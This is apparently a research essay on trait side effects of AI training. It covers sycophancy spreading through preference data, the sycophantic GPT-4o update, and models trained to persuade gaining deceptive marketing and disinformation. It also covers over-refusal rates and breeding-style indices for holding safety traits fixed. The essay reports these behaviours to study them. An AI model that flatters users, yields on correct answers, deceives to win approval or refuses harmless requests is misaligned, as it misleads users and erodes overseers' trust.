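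If approval steadily selected for agreement, newer models should be more sycophantic than older ones. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found no substantial trend of this kind. Either the benefit of agreeing has levelled off, as in Naveed and Fain's experiment, or developers have been working against sycophancy.

### Sycophancy that no rater rewarded

Preference training can also spread sycophancy when nobody has selected for it. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 3, whose training data is public. They asked 1,000 questions that the model answered correctly and then challenged each answer in 11 ways, such as "Are you sure?" The model switched to a wrong answer 12 per cent of the time before preference training and 32 per cent afterwards.

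About half of the preference data paired an answer from Qwen3-32B, labelled as better, with one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. Qwen3-32B was also 22.5 times as likely as the smaller model to give in when challenged. A model trained on these pairs alone gave in 35 per cent of the time. When the researchers swapped the labels, the rate fell to 0.6 per cent. They repeated the experiment with 15 pairs of teacher models, and the log ratio of the two teachers' sycophancy rates explained 76 per cent of the variation in the students' sycophancy.

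The preferred answers agreed with the user slightly less often than the rejected ones (5.9 per cent of the time, compared with 6.4 per cent). When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the preferred one in 10.6 per cent of cases. Removing the 60,000 most suspicious pairs did not reduce sycophancy.

In the Qwen pairs, the label depended only on which model had written the answer, so agreeing with the user could not have affected it. Sycophancy was a hitchhiking trait here, because the developers selected for the larger model's better answers and also got its habit of giving in to users, much as student models in subliminal learning pick up a teacher's preferences from lists of numbers. Better raters would not have prevented this, because no raters were involved. Blank and colleagues suggest choosing teachers that are about equally sycophantic.

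Preference training does not always increase sycophancy. In Tülu 3, another open model, it slightly reduced the rate. Tülu 3's preference data used answers from many models, judged by a GPT model, so no single teacher's habits dominated. The tests covered only factual questions and student models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, traced two forms of sycophancy through 13 versions of open models. Every base model already moved towards an answer that someone suggested in the prompt, and moved more when that person was a professor than when they were an unreliable stranger. The other form is dropping a correct answer when the user objects without giving a reason. Base models mostly kept their answers, but every version with further training dropped them more often.

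That second habit was already present after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training, so user approval cannot fully explain sycophancy. Preference training then reduced the habit in Tülu 3 and increased it in OLMo 2. This fits Shapira and colleagues' formula, in which training can amplify only what a model already does some of the time.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Developers can also use approval to select among finished models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

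The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, and changed the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that users' votes sometimes favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum post, quotes the company's first statement, which said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

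| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of skills and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | Not part of the release process |

OpenAI went ahead with the release because of positive signals from users. It began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

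The user trial was a poor check on the new reward because both relied on users' immediate reactions, including thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. If agreement earns approval, a model that training has made more agreeable will also do better in such a trial. Training and the trial therefore probably both selected for agreement, although OpenAI never wanted it. But the company did not publish a comparison of the update with and without the new reward, so it is unknown how much the reward contributed. OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy before release and block a launch over behaviour problems even when user trials look good.

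### Length

Much of the apparent success of early preference training came from longer answers. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Prasann Singhal and colleagues found that most of the increase in reward in their experiments was due to length. When they replaced the reward model with a rule that rewarded only length, they still got most of the improvement over supervised fine-tuning that ordinary preference training had produced.

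That second experiment was designed so that length caused the reward. It is less clear whether the answers improved, because they may have contained more useful material or the judges may have shared the reward model's bias. The models are also several generations old.

Developers now correct for length with penalties like Beam's or by changing the training method. SimPO, a 2024 preference-training method, scores an answer by its average log-probability per token instead of the total, so length affects the score less. Blank and colleagues found that SimPO increased sycophancy at least as much as the standard method did, so correcting for length did not stop sycophancy from hitchhiking in their experiments.

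Nor do people always want longer answers, as Beam's raters showed when their preferences shifted from coverage to focus.

### Refusals

Users tend to mark down refusals, but the penalty varies with the reason and the wording. Stefan Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. Refusals on ethical grounds won less often than both ordinary answers and refusals on technical grounds, such as being unable to open a file. The penalty was smaller when the request was highly sensitive or the refusal was detailed and specific to it. These are correlations, and the two kinds of refusal usually follow different requests, so the gap between them may reflect the requests as well as the reasons.

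*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) compares several ways of responding to the same kinds of request. Users reacted worst to direct refusals and least badly to partial compliance, in which the model gives general information without details that someone could act on. The type of response explained about 22 per cent of the variation in how ethically appropriate the response seemed to users, while the user's intent explained almost none. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) cites earlier studies in which users preferred refusals that included an explanation and alternatives.

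The wording of a refusal can itself raise user approval, and selecting for such wording need not make a model less safe. For example, an explanation can make a refusal more acceptable without revealing what the model is withholding. Partial compliance is riskier because it raises the rating partly by giving users some of what they asked for. If developers selected only for approval, refusals could reveal more with each version until they no longer withheld anything important. To notice this, developers would have to measure what refusals reveal separately from how users rate them.

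### Warmth and accuracy

Developers may also train a model to sound warm in the hope that users will like it. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher tested what else this training changes. They instructed a language model to rewrite example answers to be more caring, personal and reassuring, but to keep every fact, add little length and avoid new formatting. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten answers.

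The warm models had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the original models on tests that included factual questions, conspiracy theories and medical advice. They were also more likely to endorse a user's false belief, especially when the user sounded sad. Their scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the problem.

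The training examples did not reward mistakes, which makes the loss of accuracy look like a correlated response. Forgetting is a less likely explanation, because models fine-tuned to sound cold did not lose accuracy in the same way. The link might come from pretraining text, in which people comforting someone often avoid contradicting them. It might also come from the rewriting instructions, which asked for answers that validated the user's feelings. A model could easily extend that to validating the user's beliefs. Training a model on warm answers that openly correct the user would show whether warmth can be separated from the loss of accuracy.

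### Competing for sales, votes and attention

Approval can also be a purchase, a vote or a click. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to win over simulated audiences in three settings and measured how the models' honesty changed. All figures are relative increases.

| Setting | Gain in success | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Selling products | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
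| Election campaigns | 4.9% larger vote share | 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

These side effects appeared even when the models were instructed to stay truthful. The largest figure is a relative increase, so it doesn't show how common the behaviour was to begin with. Disinformation would rise by about 189 per cent if it went from 1 post in 100 to 3, or from 20 to 58. Simulated audiences may also be easier to deceive than real customers, who can return a product and stop trusting the seller.

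The figures do not show whether deception won the sales or only accompanied more persuasive writing. If deception won them, there was selection for deception, and honest pitches, however well written, would lose to dishonest ones. Otherwise, a developer could train out the false claims and keep the persuasive style. Researchers could test this by removing the false claims from half of the pitches, leaving the rest of the text alone, and showing the edited and unedited pitches to the same simulated customers.

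## Improving capability while holding safety traits fixed

Selecting for capability can reduce candour as a side effect, but a developer can offset the decline by selecting for candour too. Plant and animal breeders select for several traits at once with a selection index, which combines an individual's trait scores into one weighted total. They breed from the individuals with the highest totals. Excellence in Breeding's *Linear selection indices in modern plant breeding* traces the method to Smith's work on plants in 1936 and Hazel's on animals in 1943.

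### The Smith–Hazel index and the restricted index

For two traits with measured scores x₁ and x₂, the index is:

Index = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂

The breeder first decides how much a unit of improvement in each trait is worth. Smith and Hazel showed how to turn a list of these values, a, into the weights that give the largest expected gain in total value:

b = P⁻¹Ga

If the traits are uncorrelated, each weight is the trait's value multiplied by its heritability. Suppose a developer values capability and candour equally, but the heritability is 0.8 for capability scores and 0.2 for candour scores because the candour test is noisy. The weights are then 0.8 for capability and 0.2 for candour. Candour gets less weight because a high score on its test may be mostly luck.

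This index lets a trait decline whenever gains in other traits are worth more than the loss. In 1959 Oscar Kempthorne and Arne Nordskog found the best weights for a breeder who wants the expected change in certain traits to be zero:

b* = [I − P⁻¹C(C′P⁻¹C)⁻¹C′]b

Here b is the ordinary list of weights and I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list unchanged. C contains the column of G for each trait the breeder wants to hold fixed, and C′ is C with its rows and columns swapped. The rest of the bracket removes the part of the ordinary weights that would change the fixed traits. According to *The statistical theory of linear selection indices from phenotypic to genomic selection*, Mallard later generalised the method to nonzero changes, so a breeder can also aim to improve a trait by a set amount.

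### The cost of holding candour steady

In the earlier example, capability had a variance of 1, candour had a variance of 0.5, and their covariance was −0.3. Assume that both traits are fully heritable, so P equals G. Give capability a weight of 1 and candour a weight of k. Candour stays the same on average if its covariance with the index is zero:

−0.3 + 0.5k = 0, so k = 0.6

The change in any trait is the selection intensity, i, times the trait's covariance with the index, divided by the standard deviation of the index. For capability:

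Covariance with the index = 1 + 0.6 × (−0.3) = 0.82
Variance of the index = 1 + 2 × 0.6 × (−0.3) + 0.6² × 0.5 = 0.82
Gain = i × 0.82 / √0.82 = 0.91i

Selecting on capability alone gives a gain of i, so holding candour steady costs 9 per cent of the gain.

The same steps give a general formula. The weight of 0.6 is minus the slope of a regression that predicts capability from candour. The index therefore measures how much more capable a model is than we would expect from its candour. If r is the correlation between the traits and σ is the standard deviation of capability, the regression leaves a variance of σ²(1 − r²) unexplained. This is both the variance of the index and its covariance with capability, so:

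Gain = i × σ²(1 − r²) / (σ√(1 − r²)) = iσ√(1 − r²)

The developer keeps 91 per cent of the gain when r is −0.42 but only 44 per cent when r is −0.9, provided it selects the same share of candidates either way.

Because the formula squares r, holding candour fixed reduces the capability gain by the same amount whether the correlation is positive or negative. When it is positive, the developer also gives up the improvement in candour that selecting for capability would have produced. *Optimum breeding strategies using genomic and phenotypic selection* compared ordinary and restricted indices when both traits had value. The ordinary index raised total merit 13.5 per cent more than the restricted one when the traits were negatively correlated, and 112.2 per cent more when they were positively correlated. A developer should therefore fix a safety trait only if it would otherwise decline.

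### Milk yield and fertility in Holstein cattle

In a well-documented case, selecting dairy cattle for milk yield harmed their fertility. *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* (Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues, 2019) reports that the average yield of US Holsteins rose by 79 per cent between 1964 and 2004, from 6,309 to 11,324 kilograms a year. By 2004 the cows took about 30 days longer to conceive.

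The University of Minnesota had kept an unselected herd since 1964, in the same conditions as a herd selected for milk. Yield and fertility stayed the same in the unselected herd and followed the national trends in the selected one, so changes in feed or management are unlikely to explain those trends. Since breeders were not selecting for low fertility, this is strong evidence of a correlated response.

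In 2003 the US Department of Agriculture added daughter pregnancy rate, a measure of fertility, to its Net Merit index. *Fertility and calving ease in Net Merit* (VanRaden and Seykora, 2003) states that the trait received 7 per cent of the total emphasis, and that the new index had a correlation of 0.98 with the old one among recently tested bulls. The change therefore altered the ranking of bulls only slightly.

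A larger improvement came after 2008, when breeders began using genomic selection, which predicts an animal's traits from its DNA. García-Ruiz, Cole and colleagues (2016), in *Changes in genetic selection differentials and generation intervals in US Holstein*, found that the genetic trend in fertility went from near zero to strongly favourable, and that yield also improved faster than before. Fertility has low heritability, so a cow's own record is a poor guide to what her daughters will inherit. The broader index gave breeders a reason to select for fertility, and DNA testing let them do it accurately.

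Selection does not explain all of the rise in fertility. *Factors That Optimize Reproductive Efficiency in Dairy Herds* reports that observed fertility has risen more than its genetic component since 2000, which suggests that better management of breeding also helped. The rise also began before fertility entered the index, possibly because the index already favoured cows with long productive lives, and farmers often cull cows that fail to conceive.

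Breeders of Norwegian Red cattle have included fertility in their selection index for decades. *Genetic control of reproduction in dairy cows under grazing conditions* reports that several measures of the breed's fertility stayed roughly constant between 1985 and 2005, while dairy cattle elsewhere became less fertile. This comparison is weaker evidence than the Minnesota herds, because breed and farming conditions also differed.

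### Penalties on an unwanted trait

AI developers have several methods that resemble a breeder's.

| Breeding method | AI method | What the developer sets |
|---|---|---|
| Index with fixed weights | Penalty on an unwanted trait | Size of the penalty |
| Restricted index | Constrained reinforcement learning | Limit on the trait's average |
| Restricted index | Projection of updates | Directions in the weights to avoid |
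| Minimum standard for breeding animals | Release threshold | Lowest acceptable score |

The simplest method subtracts a penalty from the reward. Soubki and colleagues suggest this as a remedy for hitchhiking traits, though they did not test it:

New reward = task reward − λ × score for the unwanted trait

During training, the developer scores each sampled answer on both the task and the unwanted trait, and the update favours answers with a high combined reward. If two answers are equally correct, the update favours the one that shows less of the trait.

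Choosing λ is difficult. If the unwanted trait is lack of candour, λ has to be 0.6 in the example above. If the covariance later strengthened from −0.3 to −0.45, λ would have to be 0.9, and a developer who kept the old penalty would see candour decline again.

In some of Beam's training tasks, simulated users gave details only when asked, so asking questions helped the model succeed. Beam carried this habit into ordinary conversations, where it asked unnecessary questions, and Reflection AI used penalties to reduce them.

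The company added two graders to the reward for helpfulness. One penalised unnecessary content, including follow-up questions and self-validation. The other penalised withheld content, such as when the model asked for clarification instead of answering, or refused without good reason. The company weighted each kind of flag according to how often human labels confirmed it.

Reflection AI multiplied the reward by the graders' factors instead of subtracting a fixed amount. A factor of 0.5, for example, would lower a reward of 0.8 by 0.4 but a reward of 0.2 by only 0.1. The penalty is therefore largest for the answers that training would otherwise have favoured most.

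Follow-up questions and clarifications became less common, but the company gives no figures for the reduction or for any loss of capability. Using both graders was sensible because a model penalised only for saying too much could avoid the penalty by leaving out something useful. A further check would be whether the model still asks for more information when it cannot complete a request without it.

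### Constrained reinforcement learning

Constrained reinforcement learning adjusts λ during training, so the developer chooses a limit instead of a penalty. Josef Dai and colleagues applied this to language models in *Safe RLHF* (2023). People judged pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers trained one scoring model on each set of judgements. The helpfulness model supplied the reward, and the other supplied a cost that was higher for more harmful answers. The main training repeated three steps:

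1. The language model writes answers, and the scoring models give each a reward and a cost.
2. An update favours answers with a high value of reward minus λ times cost.
3. If the average cost is above the limit, λ increases. If it is below the limit, λ decreases, but never below zero.

The researchers put Alpaca-7B, a small, older model, through three rounds of this training. The share of harmful answers to their test prompts fell from 53 to about 2 per cent, and human judges also found the final model more helpful. However, Alpaca had had little safety training, so there was plenty of room to improve both traits. The result doesn't show how much capability a model that was already fairly safe would lose under the constraint.

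Limiting the average cost can also allow rare but severe failures. If 99 answers each had a cost of −1 and one had a cost of 50, the average would be −0.49, which satisfies a limit of zero.

### Projecting updates away from safety

Projection changes the update itself and leaves the reward alone. The developer first calculates g, the direction in which a small change to the weights would improve capability fastest. They then calculate s, the corresponding direction for the safety trait, and subtract the part of g that lies along s:

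New update = g − (g·s / |s|²)s

The model with two weights from the section on correlated response shows why this resembles a restricted index. Its two weights affect capability by g = (1, 0) and candour by s = (−0.3, 0.64). The dot product of g and s is −0.3 and |s|² is about 0.5, which gives:

New update = (1, 0) + 0.6 × (−0.3, 0.64) = (0.82, 0.38)

The effects on candour cancel out (0.82 × −0.3 + 0.38 × 0.64 ≈ 0). The new update has a length of about 0.91 and raises capability by 0.82. If the developer scales it up to the length of the original update, capability rises by 0.91. The factor of 0.6 and the 9 per cent smaller gain in capability are the same as for the restricted index.

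This version also cancels updates that would have improved the safety trait. Tianhe Yu and colleagues avoided the equivalent problem in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) by projecting only when two tasks' gradients conflict.

Results for language models are mixed. In *Safe LoRA* (2024), Chia-Yi Hsu and colleagues identified safety-related directions from the difference between a chat model's weights and its base model's, then projected the changes from fine-tuning onto those directions in selected layers. Even after fine-tuning on purely harmful examples, the corrected model remained about as safe as the original. But in the 2026 study described earlier, removing the persona directions from the weight updates made almost no difference, although removing them from the model's internal activity prevented misalignment.

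Whether projection works evidently depends on which directions the developer chooses and where they intervene. Both studies tested protection against harmful training data, so they are weak evidence of how much projection would reduce capability gains in ordinary training for mathematics or code. The calculation is also accurate only for small steps and for the prompts the developer used to find s.

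### Minimum scores for release

A developer using a release threshold rejects any candidate that scores too low on a safety trait, however capable it is. OpenAI in effect did this when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for not meeting its standard on authorised scope and honest reporting. This meant giving up the entire release, including the model's improved persistence.

A weighted average can hide a failure that a minimum score for each category would reveal. To compare versions of Beam, Reflection AI rescaled their test results, averaged them within categories such as safety and instruction following, and then averaged the categories with equal weight. If there were five categories, a rise of 0.05 in each of the other four would offset a fall of 0.2 in safety. The company used this average as a target for improvement, although under its principles the model must never trade away safety.

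Minimum standards can also be useful during training. For prompts with about 22 requirements on average, Reflection AI rewarded an answer only if it met every requirement. This produced more answers that met all the requirements than rewarding the average number met.

### When a steady score conceals a decline

All these methods depend on good measurement of the safety trait. Suppose that luck, such as which questions happened to be in the test, adds 0.5 to the variance of the candour scores. Their total variance is then 1, although the heritable variance is still 0.5. A developer who used only the measured scores would give candour a weight of 0.3:

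Change in the score: −0.3 + 0.3 × 1 = 0
Change in heritable candour: −0.3 + 0.3 × 0.5 = −0.15

Without any restriction, the change would have been −0.3 before dividing by the standard deviation of the index, so about half of the decline remains. The chosen models look as candid as the rest only because some of them were lucky in the test, and retesting them on new questions would reveal the decline. The correct weight is still 0.6, but the noise makes the index less accurate, so the gain in capability falls from 91 to 82 per cent of the unrestricted gain.

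Better sampling would not help if the test measured the wrong thing. Daughter pregnancy rate measures how quickly cows become pregnant. *Genome-wide association and genomic prediction for a reproductive index summarizing fertility outcomes* points out that it doesn't account for the number of inseminations needed. *Targeted use of automated estrus detection and strategies to improve fertility outcomes* adds that a cow might score well because she ovulates sooner after calving, conceives more easily or shows stronger signs of heat. Breeders could therefore keep the score steady while cows conceived less easily but showed stronger signs of heat. Dairy Herd Management's *The New Math of Merit* (2026) reports that the US evaluation system overhauled its fertility measures in August 2026, partly to remove the influence of the environment.

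A test of candour might count how often a model admits doubt. The count could stay the same even if the model expressed more doubt about trivial points and hid more of its serious mistakes.

### Unstable correlations and unmeasured traits

The correct weight also changes as selection proceeds. Hazel argued that variants that improve both traits spread first, leaving mainly variants that improve one and worsen the other. If the correlation between capability and candour moved from −0.42 to −0.9 as a result, the share of the gain that the developer could keep would fall from 91 to 44 per cent. The developer would have to measure the correlation again as training progressed, because a restriction that gave up little capability at first might later give up much more.

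Traits that nobody measures are harder to handle. Hereford and colleagues expect that in most natural populations many unmeasured traits are under direct selection and influence the measured ones. A restriction can also create a new side effect. Suppose directness, meaning how readily a model commits to an answer, has no covariance with capability but a covariance of −0.2 with candour. Selecting for capability alone would leave directness unchanged. Adding the weight of 0.6 on candour would lower directness, because 0.6 × (−0.2) is −0.12.

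The developer could measure directness and fix that too, but every additional restriction leaves fewer ways to improve capability. An index of ten traits has ten weights, and each independent restriction determines one of them in terms of the others. For example, suppose that several safety traits each have a correlation of −0.42 with capability and are uncorrelated with one another. Holding n of them fixed leaves √(1 − 0.18n) of the capability gain:

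| Safety traits held fixed | Capability gain remaining |
|---|---|
| 1 | 91% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 3 | 68% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 5 | 32% |

Holding several safety traits fixed reduces capability gains less if the traits are closely correlated, because fixing one then largely fixes the others. Some restrictions conflict, however. A model could refuse every harmful request by refusing everything, so a developer also has to measure how it responds to harmless requests. In Reflection AI's tests, Beam refused or redirected 88.9 per cent of harmful requests and complied with 81.5 per cent of harmless ones.

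### Fixing a trait, setting a minimum or breaking the correlation

The original example can also be used to compare a fixed average with a minimum level. Suppose a developer keeps the best tenth of a large population of models, capability and candour follow bell curves, and both are fully heritable. The changes are in standard deviations of each trait:

| Selection rule | Change in capability | Change in candour |
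|---|---|---|
| Highest capability | +1.75 | −0.74 |
| Restricted index | +1.59 | 0 |
| Highest capability among models with at least average candour | +0.98 | +0.59 |

The restricted index keeps average candour the same with the smallest loss of capability, but it can accept a very capable model that is not candid. This matters if the developer will release only one of the chosen models, because users will get that model, not the average. A minimum level of candour excludes such models. It loses more capability here because it also raises average candour, and a lower minimum would lose less.

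If the correlation (r) between capability and candour were zero, the developer could keep the whole gain in capability without losing candour. A developer can try to break the correlation by adding training examples that show both capability and candour, or by inoculation prompting, which changes what the examples imply about the model.

Another approach is to train for different traits separately. Reflection AI trained one version of Beam for reasoning and agentic tasks and another for helpfulness, safety and conversation. It then used both as teachers to train a single student model on the student's own answers, choosing whichever teacher suited each kind of task or mixing the two. The company could then adjust one set of traits without retraining for the other. But the traits can become linked again in the student, because all its behaviour depends on the same weights. The separation also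 did not prevent the unnecessary questions, which arose during the conversational teacher's training.

Traits are hardest to separate when they share a mechanism. The cattle gene *DGAT1* has a large effect on milk production, but Ma and colleagues note that its variants changed little in frequency after the mid-1980s. This is apparently because breeders wanted more milk, fat and protein, and selecting for more fat at this gene reduces the yield of milk and protein. Breeders could still improve all three through other genes. Similarly, a developer who finds that an internal feature increases capability but reduces candour may have to look for other changes that improve capability.
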